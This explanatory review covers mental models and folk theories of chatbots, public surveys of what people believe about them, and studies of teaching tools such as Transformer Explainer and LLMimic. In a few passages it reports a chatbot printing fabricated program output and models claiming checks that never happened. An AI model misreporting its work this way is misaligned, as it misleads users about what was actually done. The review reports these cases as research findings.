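# How explanatory interfaces shape public and policymaker beliefs about language models

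## What mental models and folk theories are, and how a language model produces text

A language model is a computer program that continues text, and it is the core of chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Few users know how it works inside, but they may have seen an explanatory interface, which is a display, text or demonstration offered as an explanation of how a model produced its output. Examples include a bar chart of likely next words and the "thinking" text that some chatbots print before an answer. Teachers, journalists and companies use these interfaces, and viewers draw conclusions from them about what the software is, what it can do and how dangerous it might be.

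Suppose two people look at the same demonstration. The screen shows an unfinished detective story that ends "so the murderer must have been the", and below it a list of candidate words with percentages, starting with "gardener" at 61%, "butler" at 14% and "doctor" at 6%, followed by many less likely words. One viewer reasons that a system could favour "gardener" only by following the clue about the muddy boots, and concludes that the model thinks. The other sees a list of words with probabilities, much like the suggestions above a phone keyboard, and concludes that the model cannot think. Both have read the list correctly, but it doesn't show how the model produced the percentages, so each viewer assumed an explanation.

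The example is invented, but *The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025), a study of manipulative patterns in chatbot replies, found the same split among its participants. Some took flattering or authoritative replies as attempts by the system to persuade them, while others insisted that it was merely predicting text. In *Six misconceptions about large language models*, Lin (2026) describes the same two poles in public and scientific debate, "just autocomplete" and "protominds". Lin argues that people who use either slogan mistake a real feature of these systems for the whole.

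### Mental models and folk theories

A mental model is a person's working picture of how a system operates, which they use to predict what it will do. In the classic account, the 1983 chapter *Some Observations on Mental Models*, the psychologist Donald Norman distinguished the system itself from the conceptual model that a teacher or designer invents to describe it, and from the mental model that the user ends up with. An explanatory interface offers a conceptual model, but the viewer's mental model may not come to resemble it. Norman thought that all too often the two do not match.

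Norman watched people think aloud while doing arithmetic on pocket calculators. They were reasonably experienced, yet they pressed CLEAR several times before each problem, even on machines that didn't need clearing. One explained that "sometimes it doesn't register". The habit made sense because one type of calculator needed two presses, and extra presses worked on every machine and saved the effort of remembering which was which. Norman concluded from cases like this that mental models are incomplete and unstable, that people have trouble "running" them in their heads, and that they mix up similar devices. That last tendency matters for chatbots, which have a text box much like a search engine's. Lin cites user research in which people confused generating an answer with searching for one.

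A folk theory is an informal explanation of a technology that non-experts build from experience, hearsay and analogy. Much of the research on folk theories of software began with social media feeds, where a hidden program decides which posts a person sees. Eslami and colleagues interviewed 40 Facebook users for *First I “like” it, then I hide it* and collected ten folk theories of how the feed chose its posts. They also showed users an interface with "seams", meaning visible hints about what the automation was doing. With those hints, users could develop theories quickly, and they made plans based on those theories. Seeing part of a mechanism can therefore be enough for people to form theories about it, though the theories may be wrong.

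DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), treat the two terms as closely related. Roughly, they describe a mental model as a blueprint of how a system works, and a folk theory as a looser, less mechanical set of guiding beliefs about the whole system. For a language model, "It picks each word from a ranked list" is part of a mental model, while "It's just autocomplete" is a folk theory because it judges the whole technology. The 28 people DeVito and colleagues interviewed drew their theories from sources inside and outside the platform, and most combined several.

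"Folk" describes the kind of explanation and implies nothing about the person who holds it. Lin points out that researchers and policymakers can hold a folk theory alongside a technical account. Some folk theories started as expert arguments. "Stochastic parrots", for example, was shorthand for a broad critique of the scale of language models, the origins of their data and the harms of synthetic text. It became a folk theory when people began using it without that critique, as a general account of what the models are.

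### A false picture can still be useful

Norman wrote that mental models "need not be technically accurate" but must be functional. The calculator users who pressed CLEAR too often had a doubtful belief but still completed their sums. *Who's Thinking?* (Datta and Dickerson, 2023) gives the example of the pedestrian crossing button, which many people press to bring the walk signal sooner, though in many cities it does nothing.

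DeVito and colleagues likewise consider a folk theory "good enough" for someone if it helps that person reach their goals, but it may not stay good enough. DeVito (2021), in *Adaptive Folk Theorization as a Path to Algorithmic Literacy on Changing Platforms*, imagines a closeted queer user who believes that Facebook matches posts to people's interests, and so adds tags to certain posts that would never interest family members. The strategy works very well for a month. Then Facebook changes something behind the scenes, and the strategy stops working without warning.

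A false belief about chatbots can work well for one task and fail badly at another. Someone who thinks a chatbot looks up every answer in a database will do fine when asking for the capital of Peru. The same belief is dangerous for a lawyer asking for precedents, because a model can produce citations to cases that do not exist, as happened in the American case *Mata v. Avianca*. An accurate belief can also be nearly useless. Knowing that a model writes one word at a time doesn't help anyone judge whether its tax advice is right. An explanatory interface can therefore make a viewer's beliefs more accurate without making the viewer better at using the system, and the reverse can also happen.

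### The illusion of explanatory depth

People are also poor judges of how good their own picture is. The illusion of explanatory depth is the tendency to think one understands a mechanism better than one does. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described it in 2002, and Gaviria and Corredor (2024), in *Understanding, fast and shallow*, set out their procedure:

1. Participants learned to use a 7-point scale of understanding, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding.
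2. They rated how well they understood the workings of 48 items, such as a zipper or a can opener.
3. They wrote a step-by-step causal explanation of four of the items.
4. They answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and then read an expert's explanation.
5. They rated their understanding again on the same scale.

People's ratings of their own understanding fell moderately after they tried to explain, by about half a standard deviation on average (effect size 0.49). They overestimated their knowledge of mechanisms more than their knowledge of film plots, facts such as capital cities, or procedures such as cooking pasta. Later researchers found the same illusion for social mechanisms, including the consequences of policy proposals.

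After people try to explain how something works, they tend to rate their understanding of it lower. This drop is usually attributed to discovering particular gaps in their knowledge, but part of it may be a general loss of confidence. In the three preregistered studies of *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, people who tried to explain how a zipper works went on to report knowing less about how snow forms. *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, a University of Waterloo thesis, reports the same kind of spillover from helicopters to speedometers. It also reports an illusion of understanding for familiar film plots, where the 2002 work had led researchers to expect none. People do seem to start out overconfident, but a fall in someone's rating is weak evidence about which gap that person has discovered.

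One source of the overconfidence applies especially to chatbots. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* proposes that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. Someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know which button to press. A person who uses a chatbot every day knows how to operate it and may mistake this for knowing how it produces text. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* (2026) conjectures that the illusion could grow when people believe a source has given them a deep explanation but the explanation is shallow. A tidy chart of next words could plausibly have this effect, but chatbots are very different from zippers and can openers, so the inference needs its own test.

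### How a language model writes

The software first cuts the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes. A token is usually a word or part of a word. For example, "gardener" might be one token or split into "garden" and "er". The software then converts each token into a long list of numbers.

These lists then pass through a stack of layers, often dozens. In each layer, the model adjusts every token's list using information from the tokens that came before it. After a few layers, the list for "bank" in a sentence about a river differs from the list for "bank" in a sentence about savings. At this stage, the muddy boots in the detective story can affect what comes later. The numbers that determine these adjustments are the model's weights.

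After the last layer, the model uses the result to give every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, called its next-token probability. These probabilities add up to 100 per cent. Separate software then chooses one token. It can always take the most likely token, or it can draw one at random in proportion to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the random draw favours likelier tokens. The software adds the chosen token to the end of the text, and the process repeats with the longer text until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit.

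Lin insists on distinguishing the probabilities from the text produced, because people who see one answer tend to take it for the model's only answer. With random drawing, a second run of the detective story might well accuse the butler. Lin also attributes much of the blandness that people blame on "the average of the internet" to cautious settings and uniform instructions chosen by the company that runs the product.

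The weights come from training. In pretraining, the first stage, the model processes an enormous body of text and assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens at each point. The training software compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and adjusts the weights to make that token slightly more probable. The weights stay fixed after training, so an ordinary conversation does not change them. When a chatbot remembers a user's name from last week, it is because the product stored the name and added it to the text that the model reads.

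None of this settles the dispute between the two viewers, because they disagree about the long computation that ends in the percentages.

### What post-training adds

A model that has only been pretrained converses poorly. It may follow a question with five more questions, because lists of questions are common on the web. Post-training is all the training after this initial text-prediction stage, and it shapes how a model behaves. In instruction tuning, developers train the model on curated pairs of requests and good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare alternative answers, and training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of answer they preferred more likely. Developers also apply reinforcement learning to tasks such as mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the result and reward the text that led to a correct one.

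Instruction tuning and reinforcement learning change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, so they also change the probabilities it assigns to each token. Lin calls it a misconception to picture this training as a polite mask over an untouched core. The model still produces one token at a time, but its probabilities now reflect what its trainers rewarded as well as how text on the web would continue.

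A single product can combine a real filter with censorship trained into the model. Lin gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. In the company's own app, server software interrupts or overwrites replies on subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen protests. But part of the censorship is in the weights, so downloaded copies have it too. Independent groups have reduced it by training the model further on uncensored answers, which shows that it can be changed but not simply detached.

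A finished product also includes software around the model, which may treat some of the model's text as a command, run a search or a calculation, and add the result to the model's input. Such tools can make a large difference. GeneGPT, a system that connected a language model to public genetics databases, scored 0.83 on a test of genomics questions, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. A chart of next-word probabilities would look much the same with or without these tools.

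### Four ways to measure what people believe

In 2023, Datta and Dickerson wrote that they knew of no work on the general public's mental models of language models. Researchers have since filled some of this gap with methods from psychology and from older studies of explanations for AI. These methods measure different things, which explains much of the apparent disagreement between studies.

**Interviews and written answers.** The simplest way to learn how people think a system works is to ask them. The interview script for *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) has people think aloud while they use ChatGPT and then answer questions such as "How do you think ChatGPT generates responses?" DeVito and colleagues had social media users arrange cards to show what drives a feed. When participants asked whether they were right, the interviewers replied that they did not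 know. With written answers, researchers can count how many people give each explanation. For *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), researchers sorted 162 pairs of student answers about why language models produce wrong or strange text, written before and after the students trained a small model. The share who blamed the training data rose from 13 to 38 per cent.

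Open questions bring out beliefs that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. But the question may prompt people to invent a theory on the spot, and students who have just had a lesson may repeat its vocabulary without having changed their minds. Norman also warned that what the researcher writes down is "a model of a model", a reconstruction of someone else's mental model.

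In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 470 American adults to rate, on a 7-point scale, how far language models possess each of 40 capacities, such as having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. The participants were recruited online and had no specialist knowledge of computing. The researchers then used statistical analysis to sort the capacities into cognitive, emotional and physiological groups, based on which ratings rose and fell together. Items such as "having intentions" and "having free will" come closest to agency attribution, a person's belief that a system has intentions, goals or the power to choose.

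Ratings suit experiments because researchers can assign people at random to different explanations and compare their average scores, which interviews with a few dozen people cannot support. But respondents may interpret the same words differently. One may give a chatbot a high score for "remembering things" because it stores data, as a hard disk does, and another because they think it recalls the past as a person does. Averaging their scores treats these as the same belief.

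If a mental model is for predicting what a system will do, researchers can test it directly by showing people an explanation, giving them a new input and asking how the system will respond. This test measures whether a mental model is useful in Norman's sense, and it is harder to pass just by knowing the right terms. But a correct prediction doesn't reveal the reasoning behind it. Someone who thinks a language model looks up answers in a database will still correctly predict that it can name the capital of Peru.

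The test also does not establish whether people understood the explanation, as Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) point out in *Explanation Navigator*. They interviewed nine people about charts that explained an AI model's decisions on credit card limits. The model was a small one that worked on tables of figures, not a chatbot. Participants generally read the charts correctly. When they wanted something the charts left out, they often made up a plausible answer without noticing, much as the two viewers of the detective story did. Xuan and colleagues call such displays "leaky explanations". Adding charts did not reliably correct the errors. In a later online study, 316 participants became better at recognising unsupported conclusions when a conversational guide told them what the chart could not support and gave them an explanation that could support it.

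**Reliance.** The last method measures reliance, which is how often people adopt a model's answers, right or wrong, rather than what they say about the model. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues gave 604 online participants eight hard factual questions with two options each, and answers from a fictitious system named Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, and half contradicted themselves. The researchers counted how often each participant's final answer agreed with Theta's.

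Agreement is behaviour, so it is closer than questionnaire answers to what matters outside the laboratory, but it is indirect evidence of belief. People may agree with an answer because they already knew it or had no better idea. Chen and colleagues also recorded accuracy, because agreeing with a correct answer is not a mistake. An intervention can also change reliance without reliably changing ratings, so a study that collects only ratings can miss its effect. A short video presenting language models as machines did not reliably change which mental capacities people attributed to them, but it made people less likely to go along with answers that contradicted themselves.

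## What people believe about chatbots before anyone explains them

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 American adults what an AI chatbot does when it responds to a question. They weighted the sample to match the adult population and put the margin of error at 3.2 percentage points. Mishra (2026), in *How do people think AI works?*, analysed the dataset, which the pollsters had made public. Respondents divided as follows:

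| What the chatbot is doing | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Looking up the exact answer in a database | 45% |
| Guessing what words should come next, based on patterns it learned | 28% |
| Following a script of prewritten responses | 21% |
| Passing on an answer that a human writes in the background | 6% |

A teacher who shows a chart of next-word probabilities to a hundred American adults can expect fewer than thirty of them to already believe that chatbots work roughly as the chart shows.

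Regular users did no better, with 27% choosing word prediction and 44% choosing the database. The pollsters also asked about "hallucination", the usual term for a model's fluent but false statements. About half of respondents (51%) knew that it meant making things up, while 21% thought the AI was creating images in its mind and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it. Users scored slightly lower than non-users (49% to 52%), but the gap is too small to mean much. Frequent users were, however, more likely than non-users to know that AI systems learn to write from huge amounts of text. Across the whole sample, 39% chose that answer, and a third thought programmers had written down rules for how to write.

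Mishra worries that people who believe chatbots look up answers in a database will trust them too much, because they think the answers are verified facts. This is plausible, but Mishra gives no figures comparing these people's trust with anyone else's.

The 45% figure should also be interpreted carefully. Many chatbots can now search the web, so a respondent who had such a product in mind was partly right. Many people also encounter language models in search engines. In Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* (2026), 60% of US adults reported reading the AI summaries that appear above search results. Some respondents may also have rejected the correct option because "guessing" seemed the wrong word for software that is often right.

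### Familiarity and trust

About half of US adults use chatbots, and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to a Pew Research Center (2026) survey of 5,119 adults run in February 2026. *What do Americans think AI is?* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports further results from the same survey. The share of adults who had heard a lot about chatbots rose from 28% in August 2024 to 44%. When asked which technology first came to mind at the mention of AI, about three in ten people named chatbots. Another 8% named robots or science fiction, including *The Terminator*, and only 3% named search engines.

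These answers show what people associate with AI. Pew did not ask how they think it works, but it did ask how confident they were in using chatbots. Eighteen per cent of adults, or more than a third of chatbot users, were extremely or very confident. That confidence may well be justified, since chatbots are easy to use, but regular users in the Searchlight poll were no better than anyone else at saying what happens when a chatbot answers.

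Trust in chatbots is also fairly high, at least among people who spend time online. For *Large Language Models in the UK*, Enock and Margetts (2026) surveyed 2,002 British adults in December 2025. About 71% trusted chatbots at least somewhat for information about public services, 69% for legal matters, 67% for health and 63% for elections, but only 38% for personal relationships. Respondents generally trusted chatbots less than they trusted experts, online search, and friends and family, but more than newspapers and television.

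The drop for relationships could mean that people think of a chatbot as a store of facts, or simply that they doubt software knows much about love. The survey cannot distinguish between these explanations. The odds of trusting chatbots were three to five times as high among weekly users as among other respondents, but this trust could equally be a cause or a result of their use.

Enock and Margetts recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people sign up to take part in studies, and 93% of their sample had used a chatbot. They cite another British survey from 2026 in which 58% had. Their results therefore represent chatbot users better than the British public as a whole.

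### Theories people build for themselves

*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) draws on focus groups, in which laypeople discussed how chatbots work rather than choosing from a poll's list of answers. Their folk theories covered three areas: where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it uses it, what the chatbot is like, and what a user can expect of it. People built these theories by interpreting terms they had heard, such as "machine learning", by drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and by comparing chatbots with familiar objects. The theories then shaped how they used the chatbots. Focus groups can't show how common each theory is, but they show that people reason from bits of technical vocabulary, which an explanatory interface may add to.

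The words people use about chatbots may not show what they believe. In interviews for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*, a study of how people in the United States and India get their information, participants had no clear words for how chatbots process information, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking" and "reading". Someone who says a chatbot "read" a website may believe it has a mind, or may just have no other word for what it did.

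People also hold incompatible beliefs about chatbots at the same time. Participants in *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search* (2025) could think of a chatbot's source as both an unstructured mass of text and a structured database. They worried about the chatbot's limitations, some real and some imagined, and compensated by also using ordinary web searches. A poll that allows only one answer per person will make people's beliefs look more consistent than they are.

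### False expectations in programmers' chat logs

People's requests to a chatbot can also reveal what they think it is. In *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants*, O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues (2025) looked for evidence of such beliefs in WildChat, a public collection of over a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The users had free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in exchange for sharing their transcripts. The researchers knew that this chatbot could not access the web, run programs, produce images or remember earlier conversations, so a request for any of these things was a possible sign of a false belief.

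They drew 500 conversations about the programming language Python at random and set aside 92 that were not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the rest, at least two researchers agreed that the user might hold a misconception. The commonest kinds were:

| What the user seemed to expect | Conversations |
|---|---|
| Opening a web address or knowing a page's contents | 20 |
| Checks that require running the program, such as removing every error | 14 |
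| Reliable evaluation of algebra | 7 |
| Running a program and reporting the output | 4 |
| Remembering an earlier conversation | 4 |

One user gave the chatbot a link to a dataset of images and asked for a program to detect fractures in them. The chatbot wrote one, though it couldn't see how the data were arranged. Another user asked it to redo "the previous programming problem you solved", which was from a different conversation. The chatbot's output could encourage such mistaken beliefs about its abilities. In one conversation, it printed what looked like the result of running a program, although nobody had asked for this and it could not run programs.

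The counts are rough. When three other members of the team labelled 29 of these conversations, their agreement with the original labels was modest (a reliability score between 0.43 and 0.50, where 0.8 counts as strong). A user who asks for code with no errors may believe that the chatbot can test it, or may just hope that a demanding request gets better code. Some users may also have been experimenting.

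Most of these mistakes concerned the product around the model. O'Brien and colleagues found no strong evidence of confusion about the model itself, though they note that such confusion would be harder to spot in a prompt. Product features change quickly. Asking a chatbot to run a program was a mistake on WildChat, but it is a sensible request to a chatbot with a code interpreter, and the two chatbots may look the same on screen.

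### Does the chatbot have a mind?

Evidence that people believe chatbots have minds has to come from surveys other than the Searchlight poll, which did not offer "it thinks about the question" as an answer. In mid-2023 the psychologists Clara Colombatto and Steve Fleming asked 300 Americans whether ChatGPT could be conscious. Two-thirds attributed some degree of consciousness to it, and heavier users attributed more. The study came out in 2024, and in the University of Waterloo's announcement Colombatto said that for most of the public AI consciousness "is already a reality".

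That goes further than the answers support. The scale ran from 1, "clearly does not have conscious experiences", to 100, and the two-thirds included everyone who chose a number above 1. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, put the same question to 410 Americans in the summer of 2024. 43% chose 1, up from 33% a year earlier, and the median answer was 6. Most people would not rule out consciousness, but few were close to certain of it. Two online samples are too few to establish a downward trend.

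Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, found similar caution in a nationally representative sample of 825 US adults. In May 2024 the median respondent gave a 5% chance that some AI system already had subjective experience, meaning it could perceive or feel things from its own point of view. The median rose to 30% for 2034 and 60% for 2100. Among 582 AI researchers asked the same questions, the medians were 1%, 25% and 70%.

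The public and the researchers differed more over which tasks require subjective experience. Most of the public thought an AI would need it to work as a therapist or a judge, or to write complex books, but there was no task on the list for which most of the researchers thought it necessary. Someone who holds the public's view and sees a chatbot give good counselling has to conclude either that the chatbot feels something or that the counselling isn't real.

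Some features of a chatbot's replies make people more likely to think it has a mind. An earlier survey, summarised in *AI models as consciousness attributors*, found that remarks about its own thinking and expressions of emotion mattered more than apparent knowledge, though the same feature made some respondents more inclined to see consciousness and others less. *Attribution of consciousness to non-human animals* gives "I might be wrong" as an example of a remark about its own thinking. That review describes the public's attributions to chatbots as high, which is hard to reconcile with a median probability of 5% in one survey and a median rating of 6 on a scale from 1 to 100 in another. Whether chatbots seem human-like is a separate question, because a person can find a reply human-like while being certain that the chatbot has no mind. Among the weekly British users Enock and Margetts surveyed,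 45% found their interactions slightly human-like, 36% moderately, 5% completely and 12% not at all.

"Mind" also covers two different beliefs, that a chatbot is intelligent and that it can feel. Colombatto and colleagues had participants rate ChatGPT on capacities of intelligence, such as planning and reasoning, and of experience, such as fear and pleasure. The average rating was 59 out of 100 for intelligence and 12 for experience. Participants also judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, and could change their answer after seeing ChatGPT's choice, which was actually an earlier participant's. Participants who rated its intelligence higher took much more of the advice, while those who rated its capacity for experience higher took slightly less. The advice was right 62% of the time, and participants ended up no more accurate than they began. The belief that a chatbot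 is intelligent therefore seems to matter more for everyday reliance than the belief that it feels, although these correlations do not establish causation.

### Which errors each belief reveals and hides

Each belief about chatbots prepares users for some failures but not others. The table compares the four main beliefs with how models work. Its entries are inferences that the surveys did not test.

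| Belief | Errors the user will expect | Errors the user will miss |
|---|---|---|
| Database | Out-of-date entries, gaps, mistakes copied from a source | Invented citations, different answers to the same question, answers that shift with the wording |
| Script | Stock replies, failure on unusual questions | Fluent falsehoods on unusual questions, replies that nobody at the company wrote or approved |
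| Predictor | Plausible falsehoods, common myths, variation between attempts | Flattery that training rewarded, mistakes made by search and other tools |
| Mind | Misunderstandings, bias, deliberate lies | Claims to have checked something when no check took place, failure on easy tasks next to success on hard ones |

The script belief is accurate for many customer-service bots, which follow prewritten rules. O'Brien and colleagues note that these bots' chat windows can look just like a language model's. The predictor belief is the most accurate of the four for a language model, but a user who hears that the model is "guessing" may reject a correct answer.

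O'Brien and colleagues also collected anecdotes that fit the table. One of them had a colleague who believed that a university chatbot could not make anything up about a data file after someone uploaded it, much as a database cannot return a record it doesn't hold. Another told of a user who learned from a chatbot that a task would take several weeks and came back weeks later to ask how it was going, which would have been reasonable with a human assistant. A third had watched a developer ask a model why it had suggested certain code, confident that the reply would describe the model's actual reasoning.

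Starting beliefs can also determine whether an explanation helps. In *Understanding Mental Models of Generative Conversational Search*, showing people what the system was doing helped them interpret it only if they already had a more complete mental model of it.

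## Next-word probability displays used to teach how models work

A chart of likely next words shows the last stage of generating a token. By then the model has scored every token in its vocabulary, and software only has to turn the scores into probabilities and pick a token. Several teaching tools let people adjust this stage and watch the text change. These adjustments illustrate the short calculation that follows scoring, not how the model computes the scores.

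### From scores to probabilities

A token's score, also called a logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A formula called softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, T is the temperature, and exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. Exponentials are always positive, and dividing each one by the total over all tokens makes the probabilities add up to 1.

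Suppose the detective story had only three possible next words, with scores of 2 for "gardener", 1 for "butler" and 0 for "doctor". At a temperature of 1, the exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by that total gives probabilities of about 67%, 24% and 9%. A temperature of 0.5 doubles the scores before the software takes exponentials, and a temperature of 2 halves them.

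| Temperature | "gardener" | "butler" | "doctor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 87% | 12% | 2% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| 2 | 51% | 31% | 19% |

(The first and last rows add up to 101% because of rounding.)

The scores affect the probabilities only through the gaps between them. A word that scores one point higher than another is 2.7 times as probable at a temperature of 1, 7.4 times at 0.5 and 1.6 times at 2. Raising the temperature therefore brings "doctor" closer to "gardener" in probability but can never put it ahead. Temperature also does not affect how the model computes the scores for this word, though the word chosen can affect later scores.

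A real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, and the combined probability of the unlikely ones can be high enough to produce nonsense. Many systems therefore discard some candidates before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. With k set to 2, it drops "doctor", and at a temperature of 1 "gardener" rises to 73% and "butler" to 27%. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose combined probability exceeds p. With p set to 0.85 and a temperature of 0.5, the set contains only "gardener", so the software always picks it. At a temperature of 1, the set also includes "butler", for a total of 91%. At a temperature of 2, those two words total only 81%, so "doctor" is included as well.

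### Transformer Explainer

Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Transformer Explainer*, describe a free website that displays this whole calculation, along with the steps before it. They presented it at CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction. The name refers to the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The site downloads GPT-2 Small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019, and runs it in the visitor's own browser, so the numbers on the screen are the model's real ones. The data flow from left to right through these panels:

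| Panel | What it shows | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| Input bar | The text, which the site splits into tokens | Type any text or choose one of five examples, then press Generate to add a token |
| Embedding | The list of numbers for each token, and another for its position | Open the panel to see the two lists added together |
| Attention | How strongly each token draws on the tokens before it, as a purple grid | Switch between layers and between attention heads, and hover over a square for its value |
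| MLP | Each token's list growing longer as the model processes it further | Click the path to see the multiplication |
| Probabilities | The candidates for the next token, likeliest first | Set the temperature, choose top-k or top-p, and hover over a number for its formula |

Attention moves information between tokens, which is how the muddy boots could affect the model's prediction of the murderer's name. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, called the query, the key and the value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of earlier tokens and takes more from the values of those that match best. Each layer has several attention heads that do this in parallel.

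The probabilities panel expands into four columns that follow the calculation above: scores, scores after temperature, the candidates left after top-k or top-p, and final percentages. A card in the corner guides beginners through the site in 20 steps. The designers added it after an earlier test with 145 participants. In that test, 74% preferred the tool to a blog post, but some found it hard to know where to start. More than 563,000 people had used the site by the end of March 2026, according to *Transformer Explainer Shows How AI is More Math Than Human* (2026), a press release from Georgia Tech, where most of the team works.

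### What the study measured

For the main study, Cho and colleagues recruited people online who said they knew little about generative AI and wanted to learn how it works. They randomly assigned each person to the tool, a popular illustrated blog post about GPT-2, or videos by the mathematics channel 3Blue1Brown. They cut the blog post and videos to cover the same topics as the tool. Participants studied for up to 45 minutes and then took a closed-book quiz of seven multiple-choice questions.

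The tool group answered 73.3% of the questions correctly, or about five of the seven. The blog and video groups both scored significantly lower (p = 0.021 for each comparison), and the video group's average was as low as the blog group's. The tool group did better than the blog group on temperature and sampling, and better than the video group on the model's overall structure. It also scored higher than both groups on attention, but neither difference quite reached statistical significance.

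Several features of the design make these results less certain than they look:

- **Exclusions.** The researchers excluded 38 of the 128 people who began, leaving 90. They removed people who failed simple questions about the material, rushed the quiz, or spent five minutes or less concentrating on what they had to study. Such rules are reasonable for an online study, but the researchers applied them after assigning people to groups. If boring material drove away different people from engaging material, the remaining groups may not be comparable.
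- **One-sided tests.** The researchers tested only whether the tool did better than its rivals and did not allow for the possibility that it did worse. A two-sided test would double the main p-values to about 0.042, which is still below the usual threshold of 0.05, but not by much.
- **No baseline.** Nobody took the quiz before studying, and no group took it without studying. The results therefore show that the tool beat two alternatives, but they do not show how much anyone learned.
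- **No delay.** Participants took the quiz straight after studying, so nobody knows what they remembered a week later.

It is also unclear which part of the tool helped. In the tool group, 26 of 30 people named interactivity as one of the most useful features, but when they rated the features separately, the guided text came first. Scores were lower on the MLP, the only topic without interactive elements of its own. Cho and colleagues take this as evidence for interactivity, but the MLP question may have been harder.

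The video group scored lower than the tool group but rated its understanding about as highly. Cho and colleagues suggest that this may be the illusion of explanatory depth, since a smooth narrative can feel like understanding. Another possible explanation is that viewers followed the video but then forgot what it said. One viewer said that it "was not confusing, but hard to retain".

### Beliefs that the quiz did not cover

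The seven questions covered how a transformer generates text, which diagram matches its structure, what tokens and embeddings are, what queries, keys and values do, why a model has several attention heads, what the MLP is for, and how top-k or temperature affects the output. None was about whether a language model can reason, has goals or could be dangerous. The two viewers of the detective story could both answer all seven correctly and still disagree about whether the model thinks.

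Two of the tool's developers nevertheless expect it to change such beliefs. Alex Karpekov says in Georgia Tech's press release that closing the gap between experience and technical reality is crucial to ensuring that these tools are "not misinterpreted as human-like or seen as sentient". Aeree Cho says that knowing a model predicts the probabilities of the next token helps people avoid treating its answers as absolute. Both effects are possible, but testing them would require measuring whether people attribute minds to models and how much they rely on the answers, and this study measured neither.

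Cho and colleagues wanted users of their tool to see that temperature, which people often describe as a creativity setting, only reshapes probabilities. One participant who had used the tool praised it for showing how the settings change with "how much creativity I want it to have". The comment suggests that people can learn to use the controls without changing how they interpret them.

*Little Language Machine*, a tool for training a tiny transformer on a laptop, comes closer to a test of beliefs. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* describes how first-year computing students at a Finnish university used it to train a model on a text they chose, such as Shakespeare's works, and watched the output develop from random characters into increasingly coherent text. Students gave failed web searches or bad translation from English to Finnish as reasons for a model's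 mistakes 37 times before the exercise and 10 times afterwards. The study had no comparison group, so some of the change may be due to answering the same questions twice. Failed web searches also cause errors in chatbots that can search, so some students may have given up an explanation that is correct for the products they use.

### What the display leaves out

**The computation behind the scores.** Transformer Explainer shows much more than a plain chart of next words, including the actual operations and some of their values. But its attention grid for the detective story shows only numbers linking words to other words, not whether the model has represented anything like a clue or a suspect. Some participants wanted this kind of information. One asked whether attention heads agree on key words or specialise and work independently.

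Simpler lessons can give people the wrong idea of where a language model's probabilities come from. *LLMs Unplugged* (Swift, 2026) describes workshops in which more than 400 people, from school pupils to executives, built small text generators by hand. They made n-gram models, which count how often each word follows the word or few words before it, and then drew words at random in proportion to the counts. Participants reported that this demystified language models. The exercise accurately demonstrates how text is generated one word at a time, and the table of counts fully explains an n-gram model. But a large language model can also use a detail from three paragraphs earlier, such as a mention of muddy boots, which a table of words that follow "the" cannot do. Anyone who assumes that its probabilities come from the same kind of table understands the process of repeatedly choosing a next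 word but misunderstands how the model predicts that word. Neither exercise addresses whether this more complex kind of prediction can involve reasoning.

Transformer Explainer uses GPT-2, which had no instruction tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback, so its users never see a model that developers have trained to be helpful, cautious or flattering. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) introduces LLMimic, a game that includes this post-training stage. The player takes the part of the model and first chooses the next token, then imitates example answers, then picks the better of two replies, while a score rises or falls with each choice.

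Fan and colleagues recruited 274 American adults online and had about half play the game while the rest watched a video on the history of AI. Players rated their own AI literacy higher, at 55.2 points out of 70, compared with 51.4 in the video group. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money out of them for no stated reason, or recommended a particular hotel. The odds that the chatbot succeeded were 42% lower among players, but the true effect could be anywhere from very large to almost nothing (the 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.34 to 0.99, where 1 means no difference).

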